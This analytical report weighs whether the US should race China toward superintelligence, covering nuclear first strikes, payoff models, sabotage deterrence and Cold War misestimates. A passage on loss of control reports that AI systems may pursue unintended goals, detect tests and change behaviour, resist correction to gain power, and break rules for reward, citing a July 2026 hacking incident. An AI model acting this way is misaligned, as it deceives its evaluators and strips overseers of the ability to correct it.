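Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways an attacker could prevent nuclear retaliation in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The attacker could destroy all of its rival's weapons before they were launched, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or intercept the missiles in flight.

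*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a good case that AI could eventually let a country disarm a nuclear rival. Pimpale thinks this has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses a spending race. The defender would win if AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile.

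That would be a hundredfold reduction, though, and Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. Even a tenfold reduction looks ambitious given Pimpale's evidence from two space launch companies. Research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of their spending, so automating all of that work for free would cut costs only two- or threefold. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Pimpale thinks it could, since a device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing can cost over $100,000 when its components cost a few thousand.

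Prices matter less if the leader is already much richer. A country with ten times its rival's budget could afford to spend ten dollars on interceptors for every dollar its rival spent on missiles. Economic dominance might therefore lead to military dominance if money is the main obstacle.

Fearon thinks the main obstacle to a disarming strike is uncertainty about whether it would work. The strike would involve thousands of steps that all had to succeed the first time, and nobody could rehearse it in full against a real enemy. Better AI might produce a more confident prediction of success, but leaders would have no good way to check it. Lalwani similarly doubts that a president would accept without question that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

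An attacker that could destroy each of a rival's submarines with near-perfect reliability might still miss one. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the failures were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one survived. At 99% reliability, the chance would still be about 10%. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

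Pimpale proposes finding submarines with radar satellites that detect their wakes and lasers that can detect them up to 200 meters down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said this would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have limited endurance. The other side could also jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines to create false targets, or keep its submarines near its own coast. He cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

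There have been temporary exceptions. Between the 1960s and 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But finding most submarines for a few years is much easier than destroying all of them, along with every missile truck and silo, at the same moment.

Disabling the launch networks looks no easier. Fearon thinks governments could isolate them more thoroughly from other computers and use codes printed on paper. Even if a cyberattack succeeded, the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Pimpale agrees that AI is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright, but thinks it could delay or confuse them long enough to help a physical attack.

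Missile defense also wouldn't stop bombs delivered by other means. A country that expected its missiles to fail could smuggle small nuclear weapons into a rival's cities or release underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Pimpale replies that a country far behind in AI couldn't afford to keep up. This is a strong objection to a strategy of building more silos, but a weaker one to hiding a few bombs.

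Fearon's case seems stronger for leads of months, because Pimpale's scenario requires the leader to stay far ahead while it builds satellite networks and tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors in plain view. But Fearon concedes that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against a country that kept its forces as they are now, and he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officials in charge of the weapons. His countermeasures also take time, and Lalwani said that a fast takeoff could change the conclusion because the follower might have no chance to respond.

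Countermeasures such as bombs hidden in foreign cities and missiles that nobody could recall after launch might preserve deterrence but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

Leaders may act on fear of a disarming strike even if such a strike is technically impossible. Kreps and colleagues note in the introduction to their volume that deterrence depends on what decision-makers believe. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Chinese leaders with that expectation might consider sabotaging American data centers, even if Fearon is right about submarines.

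### From a better model to a stronger army

A leader also needs time to turn its AI into military power. Even if a superintelligent system designed an excellent drone swarm tomorrow, somebody would still have to build the factories, and officers would have to learn to use the drones and agree on who controls them. Fearon expects delays like these with almost any weapon. For comparison, Sytsma uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data center. AI might shorten these delays, but a lead of a few months in software could easily disappear before the leader had built many weapons.

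Enemies adapt to new weapons. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that both armies in Ukraine responded to drones with jamming and even simple netting. Any system that gives one side a big advantage becomes the other side's main target, so the leader has to keep replacing it. Weisiger also expects a new military AI to have blind spots that a determined enemy could find, since today's systems combine impressive abilities with strange failures.

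Winning battles might not be enough either. The United States had far more military power than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq but still couldn't impose the governments it wanted. Aschenbrenner's robotic police force might change this, but it would have to work in a country where many people were trying to defeat it.

A lead could still do harm even if these arguments are right. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A Chinese lead could therefore decide who controls Taiwan without letting China dominate the United States. A planner who calls both outcomes "decisive" will overstate how much the United States would lose if China took Taiwan.

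### Is it enough that a decisive lead is possible?

When worst-case planners say that China could gain a decisive lead, they might mean only that some lead could let it dominate the United States. That is very hard to refute, since nobody can rule out a fast takeoff or an unknown weapon. But they might mean that a lead of a particular length, say six months, would be reasonably likely to let China dominate. To support that claim, they need evidence about takeoff, how quickly the United States could copy China's advances, and nuclear forces.

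The difference affects the earlier calculation, in which Washington compared the cost $C$ of acting on a suspicion with the expected loss $pL$. That treated the loss as certain if China was cheating and the United States did nothing. But a secret project might produce only a temporary lead. If $q$ is the chance that the lead would be decisive, and a temporary lead does little damage, Washington should act when

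$$pqL > C$$

The example below uses the analysts' estimate of one in ten for $p$, a cost of 2, a possible loss of 1,000 and invented values of $q$.

| Lead before Washington could respond | Chance it is decisive ($q$) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 5% | 5 |
| 24 months | 40% | 40 |

A planner who thinks the mere possibility of a decisive lead justifies racing would race in all three rows. By that reasoning, Washington should abandon the agreement however good its inspectors are, so it has little reason to pay for better ones. A planner who considers how likely a decisive lead is would keep the agreement in the first row and race in the other two. This planner would pay for monitoring that exposed a secret project five months sooner, because it would cut the expected loss from 5 to 0.5 and make the agreement worth keeping.

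Defenders of racing can reply that 0.5% is much too low for a one-month lead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a secret project would lead to a fast takeoff, and that any lead would then be decisive. The expected loss is then at least 10 in every row, so both planners race. With these numbers, Washington would keep the agreement only if it put the chance of a fast takeoff below 2%. That requires a lot of confidence about something nobody has seen, though a treaty that stopped development well before AI could automate AI research would make that confidence easier to justify.

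Washington can also reduce $q$ without racing, by making its nuclear forces harder to disarm. Quieter submarines and better-isolated command networks would make a Chinese lead of any length less likely to be decisive. China could do the same and would then have less to fear from an American lead. McNamara's approach still works in this respect, but it would protect Taiwan much less, because Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on Washington's willingness to risk a nuclear war on its behalf.

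## Does racing have a worst case of its own?

So far this report has mostly treated a Chinese victory as the worst case. A race could also end with the winner losing control of its own system, or with a war started by a country that expected to lose. An official who says only that Washington must plan for the worst hasn't given a reason to race, because racing and not racing could both end terribly.

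How a government ranks these endings depends on what it cares about. Katzke and Futerman note that a state concerned only with its own survival would consider human extinction and permanent subjugation equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton considered extinction worse when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis," he said, than to risk ending mankind. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" expressed the opposite ranking.

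Maximin doesn't clearly support either racing or restraint. Compton would want an option that couldn't end in extinction, but a secret Chinese project could lose control of its system even if the United States held back. Someone who believed the slogan would want an option that couldn't end in domination, but Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country can win a race, and it might not be the United States. Both catastrophes are possible whether or not the United States races, so the worst outcome is the same either way. Maximin would favor restraint only if an agreement reliably stopped everyone from building the dangerous system, and racing only if it guaranteed that China couldn't win.

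### How racing could lead to loss of control

Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding the behavior they want, without learning why a system behaves that way. It may have learned the intended goal, or a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards in training. Rendall and colleagues note that current systems can often detect tests and sometimes adapt their behavior, so good test results are weak evidence of how they will behave later. A very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, since it could achieve almost any goal better if it had more power and nobody shut it down.

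A race would leave less time to solve this problem and draw researchers and computing power away from it. It would also encourage secrecy, making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to learn from each other's mistakes. If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may go ahead and determine the outcome for everyone.

Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing reports by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR on the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The incident doesn't show that people would be unable to stop a more capable system, or that rivalry with China caused the failure.

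Katzke and Futerman, who take no position on how likely loss of control is, argue that people who want to race have to consider it a serious risk, given their own assumptions. If superintelligence could defeat the Chinese military, it could also defeat the American one, so losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. A country could probably gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Fast improvement would leave little time to develop new methods of control when the old ones stopped working.

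This is a good argument against someone who takes a decisive advantage seriously but dismisses loss of control. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who already takes both seriously.

### Maximin and its critics

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known objection to maximin in 1975, in a reply to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker should take the dull job however small the chance of a crash, because dying is worse than having a dull job. Harsanyi added that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street.

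His objection applies to maximin arguments on both sides of the AI debate. A government that considered domination the worst outcome would have to race if racing ruled domination out, even if this lowered the chance of domination by only one in a million and created a 30% chance of nuclear war. Likewise, a government that considered extinction the worst outcome would have to hold back if restraint ruled extinction out, even if this lowered the risk by the same amount and made domination almost certain. Critics of racing therefore can't settle the question just by pointing to extinction.

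The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule against taking any serious risk seems to give clear advice only while people are looking at one risk. If regulators ban a new drug because it might be harmful, patients who needed it may die, so the rule, applied consistently, would forbid both approving the drug and banning it. It would likewise forbid Washington both to race and to hold back. Sunstein thinks people find such rules useful because some risks are more vivid to them than others. That seems to describe part of the AI debate, in which Sacks emphasizes the risk of losing to China and calls the fear of AI catastrophe a panic, while some critics of racing barely discuss what a Chinese breakout would mean.

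### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepted that maximin is a bad general rule but defended it for a limited class of decisions. Building on Rawls, he argued in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) that it is reasonable if four conditions hold:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
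- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Reliable probabilities are mostly unavailable. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, while earlier surveys put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These figures describe different events, and there are no past superintelligences to check them against. But officials can get some evidence about whether a rival is complying with an agreement. Three clean inspections of the site in western China should make them less suspicious, even if they can't say by exactly how much. Gardiner's condition therefore fits loss of control better than it fits compliance.

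It is harder to satisfy the condition that a government care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. A government might not mind giving up faster economic growth if this guaranteed its citizens a safe and independent future. But an ordinary restraint agreement doesn't guarantee that, because China might cheat and gain a decisive advantage. The most it guarantees is life under Chinese domination, and a government would care enormously about doing better than that. Racing guarantees even less, since it could end in extinction, so both options fail the condition.

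Both options can have unacceptable outcomes, so Gardiner's third condition holds but gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The realism of these outcomes is open to dispute. A Chinese lead of several years during a fast takeoff seems realistic enough to count, but a decisive advantage from a one-month lead in chatbots doesn't. Loss of control also seems realistic enough. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such AI wouldn't necessarily escape control, but the figure makes the danger hard to dismiss as science fiction.

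Gardiner's conditions don't justify using maximin to argue for either racing or signing a weak agreement. They come closer to supporting an agreement with good monitoring and a fast enough response, because the worst realistic outcome might then be a temporary Chinese lead. Washington could accept that outcome and might care less about the extra gains from winning a race.

### The danger a second racer adds

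If China is already racing, a worst-case planner can argue that the danger of a race exists anyway and that American restraint would only make losing more likely. The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues supports this conclusion because the shared cost $c$ is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. But a second racer could increase the danger, because each country would have less time for safety work, two projects could go wrong instead of one, and a crisis between them could turn into a war.

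To include this extra danger, let $d$ be the additional cost to each country when both accelerate. In the earlier example, the prize gap was 100, the advantage $g$ from accelerating was 30, and $c$ was 40. The American payoffs become:

| | China stays at baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at baseline | 70 | 0 |
| Accelerate, $d = 0$ | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate, $d = 20$ | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate, $d = 40$ | 60 | −10 |

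Accelerating against an honest rival still loses $c - g$. But staying at baseline against a racing rival now loses only $g - d$, because it also avoids the extra danger. If $c$ is larger than $g$ and $d$ is smaller than $g$, the suspicion threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{c-g}{(c-g)+(g-d)} = \frac{c-g}{c-d}$$

At $d = 20$, the threshold rises from 25% to 50%, so the United States could be 40% sure that China was racing and still do better by holding back. Once $d$ is larger than 30, the United States should hold back even if it is certain that China is racing. A worst-case planner would also hold back, because that is now the best reply to a racing rival. So would someone using maximin, since the lowest payoff from accelerating is now below zero.

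The size of $d$ depends on whether both projects would reach the dangerous stage. Suppose all of $c$ comes from loss of control, each racing project has a 15% chance of causing it, and the two chances are independent. Two projects carry a total risk of almost 28%, so the second adds 85% as much danger as the first. With $c = 40$, that makes $d$ equal to 34, just enough to favor restraint. But if the first superintelligence would stop anyone from building another, only the winner's mistakes matter, and $d$ could be close to zero. The projects might also use such similar methods that they would fail for the same reasons, which would make $d$ smaller.

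A large $d$ doesn't always lead to mutual restraint. If winning is valuable enough that $g$ exceeds $c$, each country wants to race if the other holds back, but would rather hold back if the other races. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. China could then gain by convincing Washington that it would race no matter what, and a worst-case planner would be especially easy to convince.

### The four worlds of Roussel and colleagues

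The May 2026 preprint by Roussel and colleagues models two states, one of which may be ahead. Each state either races toward superintelligence or pauses development "to maximize safety". Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth $1 - W$, and a catastrophe is worth $-C$ to both states. If $W = 1$ and $C = 2$, losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth $-2$, so a catastrophe is twice as far below losing as winning is above it.

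Let $P$ be a state's chance of winning if both choose the same policy, $s$ the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and $\sigma$ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state whose rival has paused should also pause if

$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)(1-P)-1$$

This gives the threshold, the smallest catastrophe that would make pausing worthwhile. A larger winner's advantage raises the threshold because a state could gain more by racing. The exponential term represents how much racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that has paused. Greater uncertainty makes that improvement smaller, so it lowers the threshold. A similar but higher threshold applies to pausing even while the rival races.

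The thresholds divide the possible situations into four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- In Preemption, both states race, even though they may realize that the race is likely to end badly.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

Their formulas give the following thresholds for two evenly matched states, assuming that a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe:

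| Winner's advantage ($W$) | Uncertainty ($\sigma$) | $C$ needed to pause if the rival pauses | $C$ needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, the states are in Preemption if $C$ is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. Doubling the uncertainty makes both thresholds much lower, because neither side can then count on winning by racing. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead, which the model doesn't include, would also make a pause easier to maintain.

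Subversion requires a clear lead. Suppose that $W$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy. At $C = 2$, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower races. The follower does not pause until $C$ reaches about 3.6. A government that is behind would therefore have to fear a catastrophe much more than the leader does before it agreed to stop.

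The 15% figure needs some caution because none of the surveys behind it produced that estimate or measured how much danger a race adds compared with a pause. Roussel and colleagues based it on the 5% and 31% survey figures mentioned above and on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51.4% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The model also sets the risk of pausing at zero. If that risk is 5%, the lower threshold in the first row rises from 1.6 to about 2.7, so a catastrophe would have to be considerably worse to make racing unattractive.

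Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear of an AI catastrophe is growing, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. Two of the team's seven members are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. The evidence they cite shows growing concern, but a leader who signs a declaration may still think losing to a rival is almost as bad as a catastrophe. President Trump's remarks in September suggest that he sees it that way.

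### The Manhattan Trap

War is the other way racing could end in catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman argue, in what they call the "Manhattan Trap", that if superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to their country's survival. They might attack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, since afterwards they would have no way to resist.

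Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war in only three cases. First, China might not realize how important superintelligence was. But then China wouldn't be racing, and the United States would lose its main reason to race. Second, the United States might keep its progress secret, but a huge project would be difficult to hide from satellites and spies. Third, China might think it had a good chance of winning and prefer to keep racing. The contest would then be so close that the United States couldn't slow down for safety without risking defeat.

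Espionage makes the problem worse for a country that wants a lead. If Chinese spies can steal American models, the lead won't last. If American security is good enough to stop them, China has more reason to use force.

The trap is hardest to escape for someone who is sure that superintelligence would be decisive and that both governments know it. China might consider AI important enough to spend heavily on it while doubting that an American breakthrough would destroy its nuclear deterrent. It could then race without seriously considering an attack. A supporter of racing can escape the trap with this argument, but must then accept that the race is less urgent.

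The possibility of war also changes the RAND calculation. China has the most reason to attack if the United States races alone, so the risk of war increases the loss from breaking an agreement that China is keeping. If it raises $c$ from 40 to 60, the suspicion threshold rises from 25% to 50%, even if a second racer adds no danger.

### Attacking on a suspicion

A government might also attack a country that isn't racing. In "Known Unknowns" (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modeled a state that can secretly arm and a rival that can attack to prevent it. If the rival can see everything, there is no war over a large shift in power, because the first state knows that trying to arm would provoke an attack and doesn't try. If the rival can't see clearly, the state may hope to finish arming unnoticed. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

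Suppose that a successful Chinese breakout would do the United States 20 units of harm, and that an attack would certainly prevent it but do the United States 5 units of harm. Attacking is then worthwhile if Washington thinks the chance of a secret project is above 25%. If its suspicion is just above that level, roughly three out of four attacks would hit a country that had no secret project.

Now suppose that better cyberweapons reduce Washington's loss from attacking to 1. Washington would then attack at a suspicion of just over 5%, and about 19 out of 20 attacks at that level of suspicion would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro likewise found in their own model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against countries that aren't arming. A worst-case planner would be even more dangerous, because it would treat every suspicion as true.

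### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping the peace through "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), under which each country would be ready to sabotage any rival project that threatened to give its owner a monopoly on superintelligence. Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically destroying data centers. Neither country would try to take a large lead, because each would know that its investment would probably come to nothing.

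The proposal resembles the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the state that might arm doesn't, because it expects to be attacked if it does. But that case requires each side to see the other's progress clearly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, think AI progress would be too hard to judge. They see no obvious threshold between a normal model and an intolerable one, so they expect each government to study the other's laboratories with growing suspicion, and they warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

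They also doubt that the threat is credible. As Mazarr later explained, the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, which the other couldn't destroy without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it. The threat could therefore encourage each side to move faster and hide its work better.

Mazarr argues that comparing MAIM to mutual assured destruction is misleading. Nuclear deterrence rested on assured second strikes, so neither superpower had to attack first. MAIM requires a country to act before its rival finishes, which makes waiting dangerous. He suggests that the United States and China instead formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, although he admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

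A defender of MAIM could reply that a secret cyberattack on one training run is much less provocative than missiles, and that states may sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it. This reply is plausible for attacks that cause small delays. But a two-week delay wouldn't stop a determined project, and permanently disabling a rival's computing power would probably look like an act of war.

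### Why a nuclear power might not attack

There are good reasons to doubt that either government would risk a war over AI. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence is still theoretical, and that politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. Training a model looks fairly harmless compared with moving missiles toward a border. An attack might also fail to destroy the program, leaving the attacker with a nuclear-armed enemy and the same AI problem. Mazarr adds that progress toward superintelligence will probably come in many small, uneven steps, so leaders may never feel that they have to strike immediately.

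Yet leaders have accepted a risk of nuclear war before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if one country could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. A dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also become a war over AI without anyone planning it.

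Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, write that states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves, as well as to deny them to a rival. If the leader thought its advantage was temporary, it could be tempted to attack before the follower caught up.

Katzke and Futerman think China might try a limited conventional attack or a cyberattack and hope that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict. War games are useful for finding ways a crisis could develop, but the players know that AI is the subject and that no real cities are at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how often real leaders would choose war.

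The chance of a deliberate attack is probably low while AI progress remains gradual. But for a planner who maximizes expected value, even a 1% chance of nuclear war could outweigh a small gain from racing.

### Does a lead make AI safer?

Supporters of racing can argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that a country with a lead can slow down for safety without falling behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe a scientific argument for moving quickly. Researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to control them, because methods that work on weaker systems might not work on advanced ones. The advanced systems could also do some of the research.

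Suppose that rushing through an intelligence explosion carries a 20% chance of loss of control, and that every six months of careful work halves it. A country with a two-year lead could spend 18 months on safety, keep six months in reserve and reduce the risk to 2.5%. With a seven-month lead and a three-month reserve, it could spend only four months on safety, leaving the risk at about 13%. Racing to turn a small lead into a large one might therefore be worth some extra danger now.

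The country also has to be willing to use the lead for safety. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team meant to learn how to control superintelligence. The company disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never gave it that much, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration wants American dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

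Worst-case planning makes it even harder to use a lead to slow down for safety. If American analysts estimate a lead of seven months but admit that it could be as short as one, a worst-case planner assumes one month and refuses to slow down. Evidence of a longer lead doesn't change that decision, because there could always be a secret Chinese project. The argument that a lead leaves time for safety therefore works much better for an expected-value planner, who can act on the estimate of seven months.

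A long lead reduces the risk of an accident by giving the leader time to pause, but it could also provoke the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. China might tolerate an American project that was two months ahead, because China still hoped to win, but not one that was two years ahead.

The argument is stronger if American developers would be much more careful than Chinese ones. By racing, the United States would then make it less likely that the less careful country finished first, so the second racer would reduce the danger and $d$ would be negative. At $d = -20$, with $c$ and $g$ still at 40 and 30, the suspicion threshold falls from 25% to about 17%. But American developers would have to remain more careful while racing, when they would be under the most pressure to cut corners.

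### If domination is likelier than loss of control

A supporter of racing may accept that both catastrophes are possible and still think Chinese domination is more likely. In Katzke and Futerman's earlier example, building superintelligence carried a 10% chance of losing control and waiting carried a 20% chance of an equally bad outcome, so the United States built it. If building also risked an equally bad war, waiting would be the better choice only if the chance of war exceeded about 11%. Many people who worry about war over AI would put the chance lower than that.

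Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that supporters of racing often count too few dangers. Besides AI takeover and preventive war, they list the misuse of AI by whoever controls it, a series of disruptions that causes society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that obey their users. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubts about one give little reason to dismiss the others. Five independent dangers with a 5% chance each would create a 23% chance of at least one catastrophe. Some of that risk would remain even if countries developed AI slowly.

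An American victory could also fail to protect American democracy. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who control a superintelligent system could overpower the rest of the United States as well as China. If an American project had a 5% chance of ending in a domestic dictatorship, a government that values democracy would have to count that risk against racing, just as it counts the risk of Chinese domination against restraint.

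We should compare how much racing changes each probability. Suppose that restraint carries a 20% chance of Chinese domination, and that racing would cut this to 5% but add a 5% chance of extinction. Racing then lowers the chance of domination by 15 percentage points and raises the chance of extinction by 5, so it is better unless extinction is more than three times as bad as domination, as Compton would surely have said it was.

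The answer changes if a decisive Chinese breakout is unlikely. If we combine the electricity report's 10% chance of a secret project with a 5% chance that the resulting lead would be decisive, restraint carries only a 0.5% chance of domination. Even if racing removed that risk entirely, a 5% chance of extinction from racing would make it the worse choice unless domination were at least ten times as bad as extinction.

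## What happened when states planned for the worst

Such probabilities are guesses, because nobody has raced to superintelligence before. But governments have often had to guess at a rival's nuclear and biological weapons, and declassified estimates now show how well they did. They sometimes raced against a threat that didn't exist and sometimes missed a real one.

### The German atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years because it might lead to a bomb. After German scientists became the first to split uranium, Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to urge him to support American research, because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

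Belfield (2022) tells this story in *Are you really in a race?* as a warning to people who work on AI. Germany decided against a crash program in June 1942. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg also couldn't rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. So the United States did most of its work on the bomb after Germany had dropped out of the race.

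The Allies learned slowly that there was no German bomb project to deter. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, heard this from a British colleague in the fall of 1944, and in November an American intelligence mission found German papers in Strasbourg that supported it. Rotblat is the only scientist known to have resigned for this reason. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

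In a 1985 essay, Rotblat explained why his colleagues stayed. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but by the time that fear proved unfounded, the people running it had other reasons to continue.

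Belfield thinks the scientists were arguably right to assume the worst in 1939, given what they knew. Germany had excellent physicists, and a Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb would have been a catastrophe, so an expected-value calculation would probably have supported them. By the end of 1944, that calculation no longer justified the project.

Belfield also suggests that the mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because the United States would have been unlikely to spend so much on them in peacetime. This is speculative, since fear of the Soviet Union persuaded Congress to pay for many other weapons after the war and might have persuaded it to pay for nuclear weapons too.

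### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour. The Soviets successfully tested one in August 1957, 15 months before the Americans did, and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. That November the Security Resources Panel, a group of government advisers, sent President Eisenhower *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), better known as the Gaither Report. The report warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to attack American bombers that were "almost completely vulnerable" to them.

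The panel was also pessimistic about Soviet intentions. It wrote that it had found no evidence to refute the conclusion that they were expansionist, which put the burden of proof on the Soviets. It reasoned similarly about bombers. In the mid-1950s American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, but by Belfield's figures it had only 30 of the feared M-4 model in 1956. The panel noticed that Soviet factories were making few bombers and inferred that Moscow was probably shifting its effort to long-range missiles. The inference was reasonable, but it meant that the panel took signs of a smaller bomber threat as evidence of a missile threat.

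Estimates of the Soviet missile force then fell as better evidence arrived. The 1960 figures below are forecasts from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The official estimate of June 1961 comes from a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, and the last two rows come from the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

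| Date of estimate | Agency | Soviet ICBMs on launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| June 1961 | Official estimate | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Revised official estimate | 10–25 |
| September 1961 | Air Force dissent | About 50 |

The CIA's forecast was therefore 6 to 15 times the actual number, and even the Army and Navy's was at least double it. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figure in both years.

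The true number may have been lower still. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, later recalled an estimate of exactly four Soviet ICBMs, against about 40 American ones. Belfield dates this estimate to June 1961, but the figure in the June document was still 50 to 100. The correction came in September, after American satellites had photographed much of the area where the Soviets were likely to put missiles. The low end of the September range allowed for only a few working launchers.

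Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome to deploy widely, and to wait for a better model. Yet they had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) attributes the difference partly to history. The Soviets remembered the German invasion of 1941 and worried about their neighbors, while the Americans worried about a nuclear Pearl Harbor. American analysts had expected Moscow to build the weapons that would most threaten the United States, but it built weapons that addressed its fears about its neighbors.

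Khrushchev made the mistake easier by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The bluff gained him some prestige, but it also helped persuade Americans to build a much larger force than his.

The correction didn't stop the American buildup. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs and 41 missile submarines. In his speech that September, McNamara admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, Washington would not have needed such a large arsenal. He also thought the American buildup must have affected later Soviet plans.

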